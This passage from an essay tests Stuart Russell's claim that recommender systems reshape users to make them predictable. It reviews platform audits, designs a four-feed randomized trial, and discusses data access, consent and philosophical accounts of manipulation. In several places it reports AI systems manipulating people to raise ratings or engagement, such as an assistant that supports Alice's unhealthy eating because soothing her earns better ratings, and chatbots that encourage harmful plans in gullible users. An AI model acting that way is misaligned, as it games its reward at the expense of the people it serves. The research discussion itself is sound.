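The same limit applies to an audit of TikTok in *Nature*, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 323 experiments in which they first showed sock puppet accounts either Democratic or Republican videos, then collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received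 about 7.5 per cent more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and much of that content attacked Democrats.

The imbalance remained after Ibrahim and colleagues accounted for the possibility that Republican videos were more popular. They did this by calculating which recommendations they would expect if TikTok relied only on figures such as views, likes, comments, shares and the size of each channel. TikTok could still have been responding to something they could not observe, such as how long people watched each video. The audit is evidence of unequal exposure, but measuring how the videos affected real viewers would require a different study.

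*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hosseinmardi and colleagues used pairs of bots on YouTube to separate the effect of people's own choices from that of the recommendations. One bot behaves like a particular real user, while the other picks recommendations at random. As an invented example, if partisan videos made up 60 per cent of what the first bot watched and 40 per cent of what the second watched, the extra 20 points would come from the user's own choices.

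This avoids the problem that people choose what they like, but only from the start of the test. If years of recommendations gave the user her taste for partisan videos, the comparison still attributes that taste to her. Finding that most of the partisanship came from users would therefore not refute Russell's claim, which is about how people acquired their current preferences.

### Audits with real users

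Efstratiou and colleagues compared ranked and chronological Twitter feeds collected from the same people at the same time in February 2023. Their main comparison used equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning participants. People with the same politics were more likely to see the same accounts in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. On a scale where zero means no such tendency, the chronological feed scored 0.15 and the ranked feed scored 0.06. Part of the political sorting therefore came from whom people had chosen to follow, although earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices.

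The ranked feed also concentrated attention on fewer accounts, and Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the feeds of almost twice as many participants. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility too, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for attention from Musk, verification and how people posted. If everyone sees the same few accounts, it may become easier to guess whose post someone will click on next, but the change would be in what people are shown rather than in how they choose.

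Evidence from real feeds also suggests that engagement doesn't always show what people like. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in posts from the feeds of 715 American X users with those users' answers to a survey of 19 basic values. The researchers recruited the participants in September and October 2024 and recorded their feeds with a browser extension, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a person's values than posts that matched them. People were also more likely to engage with material they disagreed with.

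*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* had found something similar on Twitter. Users only slightly preferred the posts selected by the engagement-based algorithm to those in their chronological feed, and they were less likely to prefer the political posts it selected. Someone who replies to every post that annoys her may be very easy to predict, even if the feed has never changed her opinions or shown her much she enjoys. Neither study measured how predictable users were, since both compared the contents of feeds with what people said about themselves.

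### Has anyone measured predictability before and after?

A direct test of the second link would compare how accurately the same people's choices can be forecast before and after exposure to a recommender system, under equal conditions. None of these studies did that. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there had been very little work on predictability in recommender systems. Much of the work they describe concerns how accurate recommendations can be, and does not compare people before and after using them. A company could have made such a comparison without publishing it.

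*Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) reports the nearest published measurement, from 1,037 readers who had joined the service in May. The researchers grouped articles by subject and calculated the entropy of each reader's choices across the groups, over ten days in early June and again over ten days in July. Average entropy fell by 14 per cent, from 0.718 to 0.619, a statistically significant drop. The researchers believed that recommendation rankings had contributed to it.

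Readers may well have been easier to predict in July, at least in which subject they would read about next. But new readers often try several sections before settling into a routine, and they might have done the same on a site without recommendations. The news had also changed by July, and a single dominant story could have made everyone's reading more alike. Both measurements were taken after the readers had joined, so neither measures how predictable they were before they used the service.

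## What experiment would test the claim directly?

A direct test would randomly assign people to recommender systems that differ only in their training, then compare how accurately a forecaster predicts each group's choices when both are offered the same options. Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff, sketched the core of this design in the 2021 forum thread. He suggested exposing only one of two groups to a recommender system, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the exposed group had become more predictable.

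He saw two weaknesses in his plan. It could not separate changed preferences from new information. He also expected to find no effect, and thought a null result would be interesting only if he had access to one of the algorithms Russell was writing about and as much data as it normally has.

reallyeli replied that the experiment would not prove anything about the algorithm's "intentions", which seemed the interesting part of the claim. reallyeli suggested giving the algorithm a choice between two items. People are likely to click on one of them. They are less likely to click on the other, but it makes those who do click more polarised. An algorithm that kept choosing the less popular item would probably be planning ahead. reallyeli was not sure that a natural example of such an item existed.

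Freitas-Groff's experiment measures changes in people, and reallyeli's measures what the algorithm chooses. A trial with four feeds can do both.

### Four feeds

All four feeds would draw on the same pool of items and look the same on the screen. Only the rule for choosing items would differ:

- The random feed picks items by chance.
- The myopic ranker shows whatever the user is most likely to click on now.
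- The long-horizon ranker tries to maximise clicks over the next three months.
- The fixed-user ranker uses the same algorithm and the same three months, but its training assumes that recommendations do not change users.

The random feed is the baseline because people's tastes and opinions also change for reasons unrelated to recommendations. A chronological feed would be less tedious for participants, but it depends on which accounts they chose to follow, and earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices.

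Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploited user tampering by comparing a recommender system with the hypothetical system that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The fixed-user ranker puts this definition into practice by serving as the hypothetical system. To build it, researchers need a model of users in which they can switch the effect off.

Researchers could start by giving a separate training group the random feed for several months. Because chance decides what each person sees, they could estimate how seeing an item changes people by comparing those who saw it with those who did not. They would then fit a model of what people click on and how their tastes change, and train the long-horizon ranker on users simulated with this model. Finally, they would remove the effect of recommendations on tastes from the model and train the same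 algorithm again on the new simulated users.

The long-horizon ranker would probably show partisan clips to the viewer who comes to like them after seeing three. The fixed-user ranker would keep showing her football and cookery, because it learned from simulated viewers who never acquire a taste for partisan clips.

In the fixed-user ranker's simulated users, the researchers should delete only the changes that recommendations cause and keep those that happen whatever people see, such as a general rise of interest in sailing every spring. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a related remedy for tampering, which rewards the system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. They object that someone who became interested in politics by herself would still be shown very little political content. A fixed-user ranker with that flaw would do worse than the long-horizon ranker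 for reasons unrelated to steering.

### Tests before anyone sees the feeds

Before showing the trained rankers to anyone, the researchers can run both long-horizon systems on the training group's records and compare what each would have recommended. If the recommendations hardly differ, this algorithm has found little to gain from changing these users.

reallyeli's test also fits here. The random feed reveals how often people click on each item and how much seeing it changes their later clicks. With thousands of items, the researchers can search for pairs in which one item gets fewer clicks now but more later, and check which of the two each ranker prefers. The items with the largest estimated effects will include many flukes, so the researchers should find the pairs using half of the training group and confirm them with the other half.

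Comparing the two long-horizon systems cannot show whether a ranker changes people to make them more predictable or only keener to click. The researchers can test this by training another ranker on simulated users whom recommendations can make keener but not easier to predict. If it recommends the same items as the long-horizon ranker, making users more predictable was not the reason for those recommendations. Many real changes will make people both keener and more predictable, so the result would depend on how the model of simulated users separates the two effects.

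The trial could also fail to find steering because the long-horizon ranker learned badly. To check this, the researchers can add some simulated users who are very easy to change and see whether the ranker learns to exploit them. If it does not, they can infer little from the trial about the more capable systems that large companies can build. This check only partly answers Freitas-Groff's worry about scale, because an academic team cannot match the amount of data a large company has.

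### What to measure, and when

The trial's two main outcomes should be opinions, measured by survey, and the log loss of forecasts on probe slates. The researchers would measure both at the start, after six months, and after a two-month washout in which everyone gets the random feed. The washout gives habits time to fade, since someone who has just spent weeks watching sailing videos may pick another one out of habit. A chronological feed would not work as a washout, because people on X kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

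At each date, participants might see 40 slates of ten videos and choose one from each to watch. A forecasting model would use 20 of those choices to predict the other 20. It should not use anyone's feed history, even if every history is equally long, because clicks on a random feed reveal more about the range of someone's tastes than clicks on a feed full of sailing videos. The researchers should also fit the model to equal numbers of people from each group.

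The forecaster is worth running in two versions, one using only the person's own earlier choices and the other also using the choices of people in the same group. If only the second version becomes more accurate, the group's members have become more alike but no more predictable from their own earlier choices.

Testing Freitas-Groff's worry about information requires asking participants extra questions. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) randomised recommendations on MovieLens and asked users for their beliefs about films they had not yet watched, to separate the effect of information from that of exposure. The proposed trial could show the same description and preview for every item on a slate and ask participants what they expect from each item. If two groups have the same beliefs about what a video contains and still choose differently, information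 is an unlikely explanation.

The slates will still feel like part of the app, so the researchers should also offer choices outside it. Participants might pick a free magazine subscription from twenty titles, or decide which of several charities receives a small donation. If a new sailing enthusiast also picks the sailing magazine, the change in their interests extends beyond the app. Each person would make only a few of these choices, so the results would be too noisy to be the main measure.

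### Recruits, dropout and spillover

The best recruits would be people who have never used a ranked feed, because such feeds cannot already have changed them, but these people are rare. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using the algorithmic feed when it began, and some of the rest had presumably used it before. A realistic substitute is people who are new to the platform and to most of the topics in the pool.

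Dropout could produce a false result if the feeds drive away different kinds of people. On X, participants who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7 against 20.9 per cent). A random feed will probably bore people, so more of them will drop out. The researchers should pay participants to complete the final slates even if they have stopped using the app.

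The researchers can also test how much the remaining dropout matters. Suppose 90 per cent of one group finishes and 80 per cent of another. Removing a ninth of the first group's finishers leaves 80 per cent of each group. The researchers do this two ways, each time starting from all the finishers, first removing the most predictable people and then the least predictable. If the difference between the groups remains both times, uneven dropout is unlikely to explain it.

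Spillover between participants is harder to prevent. If someone with the long-horizon feed sends sailing videos to a friend with the random feed, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates the effect. The researchers could recruit strangers from many places, or assign whole circles of friends to the same feed. They must also keep each ranker from learning from the other rankers' users during the trial.

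### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. If *d* is that difference in standard deviations, the number needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

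| Smallest difference to detect | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 standard deviations (the shift in opinions on X) | 1,090 | 4,360 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 25,200 |
| 0.027 (the fall in affective polarisation in the six-month trial of alternative rankings) | 21,500 | 86,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The comparison between the long-horizon and fixed-user rankers will probably need the larger numbers, because both systems personalise and will show much of the same content. The two groups in which Gauthier and colleagues found an effect had only 626 and 580 people. By this formula, a trial of that size would miss a true effect of 0.12 nearly half the time, although adjusting for differences between participants makes a miss less likely.

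Adjusting for people's starting scores would cut the 1,570 to about 800, if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their final scores. Testing three comparisons between feeds, with a correspondingly stricter threshold, would raise the 1,570 to about 2,100. Assigning circles of 20 friends together would raise the 1,570 to about 3,060, if 5 per cent of the variation in scores lies between circles.

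The number of slates also matters, because a log loss based on a few choices is mostly luck. Suppose, for illustration, that people's true log losses have a standard deviation of 0.4 bits and each single choice adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 bits. If researchers test the forecaster on 9 choices per person, the noise doubles the variance of the scores, and they need 3,140 people per group to detect a fall of 0.04 bits, a tenth of the true spread. With 36 choices, they need 1,960. Asking each participant for another half-hour may therefore be cheaper than finding another thousand participants.

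Researchers would need to contact far more people than will complete the trial. YouGov contacted 13,265 people to get the 4,965 who completed the experiment on X. At the same rate, four groups of 1,570 would require about 16,800 contacts, and four groups of 6,300 about 67,000. The training group would require additional contacts.

A trial of this size would be informative even if it found no effect. With 1,570 people per group and an estimated difference of zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.07 to 0.07 standard deviations. That would rule out an effect as large as the one on X, but not one of 0.05 standard deviations.

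### What the results would mean

The table shows what the main patterns would imply for the three links in Russell's claim. Unless otherwise noted, it lists differences that remain after the washout.

| Result | Do feeds change opinions? | Does the change make people easier to forecast? | Does the system change people because of that gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups have similar opinions and log loss | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
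| Opinions differ from the random-feed group, but log loss does not | Yes | No | No, though the system may steer people for other reasons |
| Log loss is lower with all three rankers, by the same amount, and opinions differ | Yes | Yes | No sign of it; drift explains the result |
| Log loss is lower with all three rankers, but opinions are the same | No | Habits or tastes became more regular, but opinions played no part | No sign of it if the three rankers do equally well |
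| Log loss is lower with the long-horizon ranker than with the fixed-user ranker, and opinions differ | Yes | Yes | Possibly; the system steers, and retraining on users who can't become easier to forecast would test why |
| The long-horizon ranker gets more clicks than the fixed-user ranker and changes opinions more, but log loss is the same | Yes | No | No; the system steers people to make them keener |
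| Groups differ after six months but not after the washout | Only while the feed lasts | Only while the feed lasts | Depends on how the rankers compared before the washout |

The long-horizon and fixed-user rankers might also perform similarly to each other but differently from the myopic one. Planning would then matter for a reason other than changing people, such as spacing out a user's favourites so that she does not get bored.

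Random assignment can show that a feed caused both a change in opinions and a fall in log loss, but not that one led to the other. A feed could make someone more conservative and, separately, make her watch videos in a fixed order. The researchers could check whether the people whose opinions changed most also became the most predictable, but this would be weaker evidence because opinion change was not randomly assigned.

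### Who could run it

In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compare seven ways of experimenting on social media and conclude that each involves a trade-off. Highly controlled settings are unrealistic, and experiments on live platforms are hard to control or repeat.

Large platforms could run this trial most easily because they have the users, the logs and real long-horizon algorithms, and they run experiments all the time. But they seldom disclose those experiments, and a company has little reason to publish a finding that its feed steers people. Academic partnerships, such as Meta's for the 2020 election, make publication more likely, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe them as rare and highly selective. A company can also change the control group's feed during a trial, as the dispute over Meta's emergency measures shows. For this trial,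 a partner would have to let outsiders inspect how all three rankers are trained.

Researchers could use browser extensions to re-rank the posts in a Facebook or X feed without the company's help. However, the platform's algorithm has already chosen those posts, so even the "random" group would get a random selection from a personalised feed. People would also have to install the extension on a computer, and many mostly use their phones. Only 784 people ran Gauthier and colleagues' extension at the start of their experiment and 599 at the end, even though they were paid extra to run it.

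Open platforms look like the best option for independent researchers. On Bluesky, outside developers can write feeds that users add to the ordinary app, and can also publish modified versions of the app. Users who switch to a modified version keep their accounts and contacts. A modified app could keep each participant on her assigned feed, show her the slates, and record what she scrolled past as well as what she clicked on. Researchers can also collect public posts and likes without a special agreement.

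Modifying the Bluesky app for a study takes considerable work. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that researchers must replace its branding, its privacy documents and the services that report data to the company, then keep their own version running for the whole study. They rate this kind of experiment low for ease of use, and low for isolation because participants still interact with everyone else on the network. They also warn that recruits from outside Bluesky may be unfamiliar with it and unlike its usual users. This matters less here because the trial needs newcomers.

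The main obstacle is sample size. The trial of three Bluesky feeds around the 2024 election had 2,000 users, or about 670 per feed, enough to detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with four feeds would require three times as many people, taking part for six months instead of eight weeks. A plausible first step is to run a Bluesky trial that can detect only fairly large effects, and to use the offline comparison of rankers to look for smaller ones.

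### What researchers can get under EU law

Data from the big platforms has become harder to get. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. The main legal remedy is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population each month.

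Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms, as described in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. They can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public. For other data that the platform holds, they must apply to a national regulator to become vetted researchers. They have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate.

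The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025) and has been slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The deciding authority rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team could not even prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in one of the authority's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers from the start.

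Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had not approved any by mid-September, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

Article 40 would not let even a successful applicant run the trial, because it gives access to a platform's data but not the power to assign users to feeds. It could still help with the third link if it gave researchers access to records of the platforms' own A/B tests, which Bruns notes they have requested. It is still unknown whether regulators will grant such a request.

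Another part of the Act provides something close to a control group, because it requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender system that does not rely on profiling users (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers could pay people to switch to it, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's chronological feed. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should stop collecting data to profile someone while they use that option. The platform would then have less data about the control group than about everyone else, so its forecasts would make the control group look less predictable. Researchers would therefore need to collect the slate choices themselves, with participants' consent.

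### Consent and the Facebook emotion experiment

The best-known warning about experiments on feeds is a study that Facebook ran in January 2012 and published with academic co-authors in 2014. For one week, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people, so that some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

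Facebook had not asked these people whether they wanted to take part. The paper treated them as having given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy when they opened their accounts. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. The effect on each person was tiny, and most of the criticism was about the secrecy and the intention to alter people's moods.

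Small effects are hard to detect in a trial that asks for consent, because they require so many participants. The largest effect in the emotion experiment was about 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small takes roughly 39,000 people per group. A company can reach that number by enrolling users without asking, but researchers who ask can usually detect only larger effects. Consent is worth that limitation in this trial, because secretly steering people would be a worse wrong than hiding some of their friends' cheerful posts.

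Consent is easier to arrange on an open platform. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that people have to choose to install a modified app, so researchers can explain the study and ask for consent then. Researchers could tell participants that they will get one of four feeds, some of which may influence their tastes or opinions, without revealing which one they have. This warning may make participants more guarded and weaken the effect, but it should do so equally in all four groups. At the end, the researchers should explain what each feed did and show participants how their own choices changed.

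Participants' friends have not agreed to take part in the experiment. In an example about misinformation labels, Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest hiding participants' new posts from people outside the study, though this makes the study somewhat less realistic. For this experiment, it would be simpler to use a pool of videos that participants watch but do not post or share.

### Whether to train a system that may steer people

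This experiment involves building a system that could learn to manipulate people, to find out whether it does, and that may seem wrong. The main argument for it is that companies may already run such systems on billions of people who have not agreed to it, and a study of a few thousand informed volunteers could provide the evidence needed to stop them. The risk to each volunteer may also be no greater than that of an ordinary evening on a commercial platform.

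That comparison with commercial platforms is weaker than it looks, because the best-documented deployed systems plan only hours or weeks ahead. A ranker that plans three months ahead could be more manipulative than anything the volunteers normally use. Average effects also don't show what happens to the people most at risk. The chatbots that learned to encourage harmful plans in simulated users did so only with the few who were gullible, and a ranker might likewise find the participants who are easiest to change. Researchers also cannot promise to undo the effects, since switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the shift in opinions.

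Most of the risk comes from the subject matter, which the researchers control. Russell's basic mechanism should work for sailing as well as for politics, so they could test it with videos about hobbies, music and history, and survey people's opinions on those subjects. Such a trial could establish whether a system changes people because doing so makes them easier to predict. It would not test his premise that people with extreme political views are more predictable, but researchers can study that without changing anyone, by giving probe slates to people who already hold such views.

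The preliminary tests reduce the risk further. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* argues that designers should estimate how a recommender would shift people's preferences before they deploy it. In this trial, the model from the training group would provide that estimate. If it predicted that the long-horizon ranker would push some people towards gambling videos, for example, the researchers could remove those videos from the pool and retrain all the rankers. If the long-horizon and fixed-user rankers recommended nearly the same things in these tests, the researchers would have no reason to expose anyone to the long-horizon ranker. An independent board should review the estimate, check participants' survey answers every month, and have the power to end the trial.

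## When does personalisation become manipulation?

Most philosophers who write about manipulation agree that it bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. They disagree about whether it must also be hidden, intended or harmful, and each account has at least one odd implication for ordinary personalisation. Experiments can't settle this disagreement. The trial of four feeds could show that a system changes people to make them easier to predict, but not that it wrongs them by doing so.

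Four invented cases help to compare the accounts. In each, an app ranks items by predicted engagement and the person changes:

- A music app leads a listener from pop to jazz over several months, with each song only slightly jazzier than the last.
- A news app shows a reader who opposes nuclear power a series of accurate, well-argued articles in its favour, and she changes her mind.
- A video app draws a political moderate into partisan video.
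- A photo app shows an anxious 15-year-old more and more dieting content, because she looks at it for longer than at anything else.

Many people would see little wrong in the first two cases, worry about the third and want someone to stop the fourth.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which openly offers arguments or incentives, and with coercion, in which a person has only one acceptable option but can see what is going on. A manipulator interferes with how a person decides, usually by exploiting a weakness such as guilt, fear or a bias in judgement.

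In one example, friends tempt a martini lover who shouldn't drink by putting martinis in front of him. They haven't manipulated him, because he knows what they are doing and can weigh it up. Other friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about alcohol's calories where he is likely to see them. These friends have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he is better off not drinking.

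By this standard, even sound evidence can be manipulative. If the news app's owner chose accurate articles to convert the reader, and she took them for an ordinary selection of news, the app manipulated her. The music app's unannounced drift towards jazz is also hidden, whereas a playlist called "An introduction to jazz" would not be. The drift need not exploit a weakness to be manipulative, because Susser and colleagues consider only hiddenness strictly necessary and treat exploiting weaknesses as a means of achieving the influence.

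An influence can be open even if people don't fully understand it. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet knows roughly why it is there, without knowing any psychology. If alcohol companies had bribed officials to require the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoke, the influence would have been hidden. Most users probably assume that a video app shows them what it expects them to like. That is roughly true of a myopic ranker, but not of a long-horizon ranker that shows a user moderate clips she dislikes because they will change her. The long-horizon ranker's influence is therefore hidden.

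The clearest case involves advertising to teenagers. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. Susser and colleagues consider such targeting manipulative beyond doubt, if it happened.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes open. His example is Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir people up, and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away from Twitter more resentful of the media and the left. She seems to have been manipulated, even though nothing was hidden from her. Susser and colleagues say that in similar cases, a person who could have resisted was moved by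 bad reasons, and a person who couldn't was coerced. Neither description fits Marianne very well, because she doesn't accept the posts as reasons and nobody has taken away her options.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. Whether a salesman is manipulative would then depend on how alert his customer is. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by focusing on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, whether or not they succeed each time.

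### Influence that corrupts or bypasses reasoning

Robert Noggle argues that manipulators move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Susser and colleagues call this the most systematic account of how manipulators work. The dieting pictures manipulate the teenager in this sense if they make her more afraid of gaining weight than she has reason to be. The reader's new belief is better supported than her old one, so on this theory nobody has manipulated her, whatever the app's owner intended. That conclusion seems better than the one that follows from the hidden-influence account.

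Whether the moderate is being manipulated depends on what the clips are like. A careful argument for higher taxes might improve her thinking, while a clip that makes her furious with people who have done nothing wrong would corrupt it. But telling the two apart requires judging how much anger a political opponent deserves, and partisans disagree about that. Noggle uses the manipulator's own view of the ideals, which is a problem when the influence comes from a ranking algorithm, because an algorithm has no view of what anyone ought to feel.

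Cass Sunstein counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflection enough. This definition fits the listener's case poorly. People mostly come to like music by hearing it, with little deliberation, so the app did bypass her reflection, but so does a friend who plays records at dinner. Carroll and colleagues' *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of graphic warnings about texting while driving, which can change behaviour without offering any new information and don't seem clearly manipulative.

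Accurate information can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to stop another person from flying by telling him about real, recent crashes. The news app, too, may have shown the reader only the evidence in favour of nuclear power, because she clicked on it. Each article would then have been accurate, but the selection would have left her overconfident. Whether the evidence persuaded her fairly therefore depends on what the app left out.

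### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues argue that any definition of manipulation by AI systems will draw on some combination of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and that requiring any one of these causes difficulties. They do not propose a single definition. Covertness and harm depend largely on what happens to the person, whereas incentive and intent depend on how the system works, so two systems could produce identical feeds and only one of them count as manipulative.

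Suppose a myopic ranker and a long-horizon ranker show the teenager the same pictures in the same order, but the long-horizon ranker picks some of them because they will make her more interested in dieting content later. If manipulation requires an intent to change her, only the long-horizon ranker manipulates her, although her experience is the same with both. If it doesn't require intent, a system that shows her one harmful picture while trying out items at random may have manipulated her by accident. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that doesn't require intent would be too lax.

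They use "intent" to mean that a system can be understood as planning for how its behaviour will affect some objective, and they make no claim about whether it has a mind. Ashton, one of the four authors, had earlier proposed a more specific test, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The photo app can observe how long the teenager looks at a picture, but it may have no measure of her anxiety. It can therefore intend her to look for longer under Ashton's test, but it can hardly intend her to be anxious, even though anxiety could be the worst effect on her.

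A definition of manipulation that leaves out harm is too broad. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive. Students may even ask for their beliefs to be changed in this way. A definition that includes harm would exclude this software, but it requires a way to tell harmful changes from good ones.

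### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues say manipulation must be intentional, because people expect natural causes and accidents to affect their choices but don't expect somebody to be secretly meddling with them. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that manipulation is the wrong complaint about much algorithmic curation, because the standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, and often nobody has one. Graff offers an account based on autonomy instead.

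Another approach is to look for intention in the people who built the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a system can have an intention to manipulate that derives from its designer's. This works for a feature that somebody designed to keep people watching, but less well if engineers asked only for clicks and the system learned in training to show dieting pictures. The paper acknowledges that autonomous systems complicate matters. It also suggests that foreseeable harm could take the place of intention, as it does in negligence, which seems more useful for the teenager's case. The engineers may not have foreseen what the app would show her, but once the company has figures showing that anxious girls receive more and more dieting content, it is choosing to let this continue if it leaves the system alone.

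Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence, which requires less than an intention to manipulate. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons they may have for doing so. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* applies a similar view to recommender systems, which may have the function of holding people's attention even if nobody intended the effect on a particular user.

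By this standard an engagement-based ranker is careless in all four cases. It showed the reader sound evidence because she was likely to click on it, and it would have shown her nonsense just as readily if that had got more clicks. She was lucky, which the other accounts miss. But this standard doesn't distinguish the teenager from the listener. Klenk accepts that manipulation in his sense can be permissible, as when parents influence small children who can't yet follow the reasons, so deciding which careless influence is wrong requires a further argument.

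One could also define manipulation as any influence that bypasses reasoning, whatever the manipulator's attitude. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives a counterexample in which someone makes a man called Daniel suddenly want to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. The writers think they can revise the definition to exclude such cases but still cover Instagram's algorithm. One plausible revision would consider why the influence continues. Instagram keeps showing a girl dieting content because it holds her attention, so training has selected the influence for its effect on her. This selection is the closest thing a simple ranking system has to a purpose, and an accidental influence lacks it.

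### Which preferences should judge the change?

Whether a change gave someone what she wants is an unreliable test of whether it harmed her, because the change may have altered what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a system's actions can change how a person rates its actions.

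Suppose the moderate rates each partisan clip −1 at first and +1 after she has seen three of them, and always rates ordinary news 0. If the app shows her ten partisan clips, their total value depends on which of her preferences we use. Ten ordinary news videos would score 0 by every standard in the table.

| Preferences used to rate the clips | Total for ten partisan clips |
|---|---|
| Those she started with | −10 |
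| Those she had when she watched each clip | +4 |
| Those she ended with | +10 |
| Those she would have had without the app, if she would have stayed moderate | −10 |
| Those she would have had without the app, if an election would have made her partisan after five visits | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained to maximise clicks over time is in effect scored by the preferences a user has at each moment. Changing those preferences therefore counts as a success if the user then clicks more.

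The table would be identical for a listener who dislikes jazz at first and loves it after three songs, so any standard based only on these scores would have to treat the jazz and the partisan clips alike. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about an example in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They note that the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same.

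Judging a recommender system by the preferences a user started with protects someone who starts out moderate, but it also treats those preferences as permanent. If a user was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would have to keep him one, and pull him back if he began to doubt. This standard can even require a change that makes someone miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

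Judging a change by people's later preferences has the advantage of hindsight. Students are often glad that somebody made them read a book they didn't want to read. But people may endorse a change only because it has changed them. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that she gives it better ratings when it soothes her worries about her health, so it does that and supports her unhealthy eating. In the end she is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

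It might help to tell people how the change came about and ask whether they still approve of it. The listener would probably be amused. The moderate might be angry, or she might now be so partisan that she is grateful for the change. The test is least reliable for people who have changed the most, because the change may also have affected what they approve of.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a much more cautious rule. A system may act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rules out the ten partisan clips, which score −10 by the moderate's original preferences, and it rules out the jazz for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many situations the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

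### Preferences about preferences

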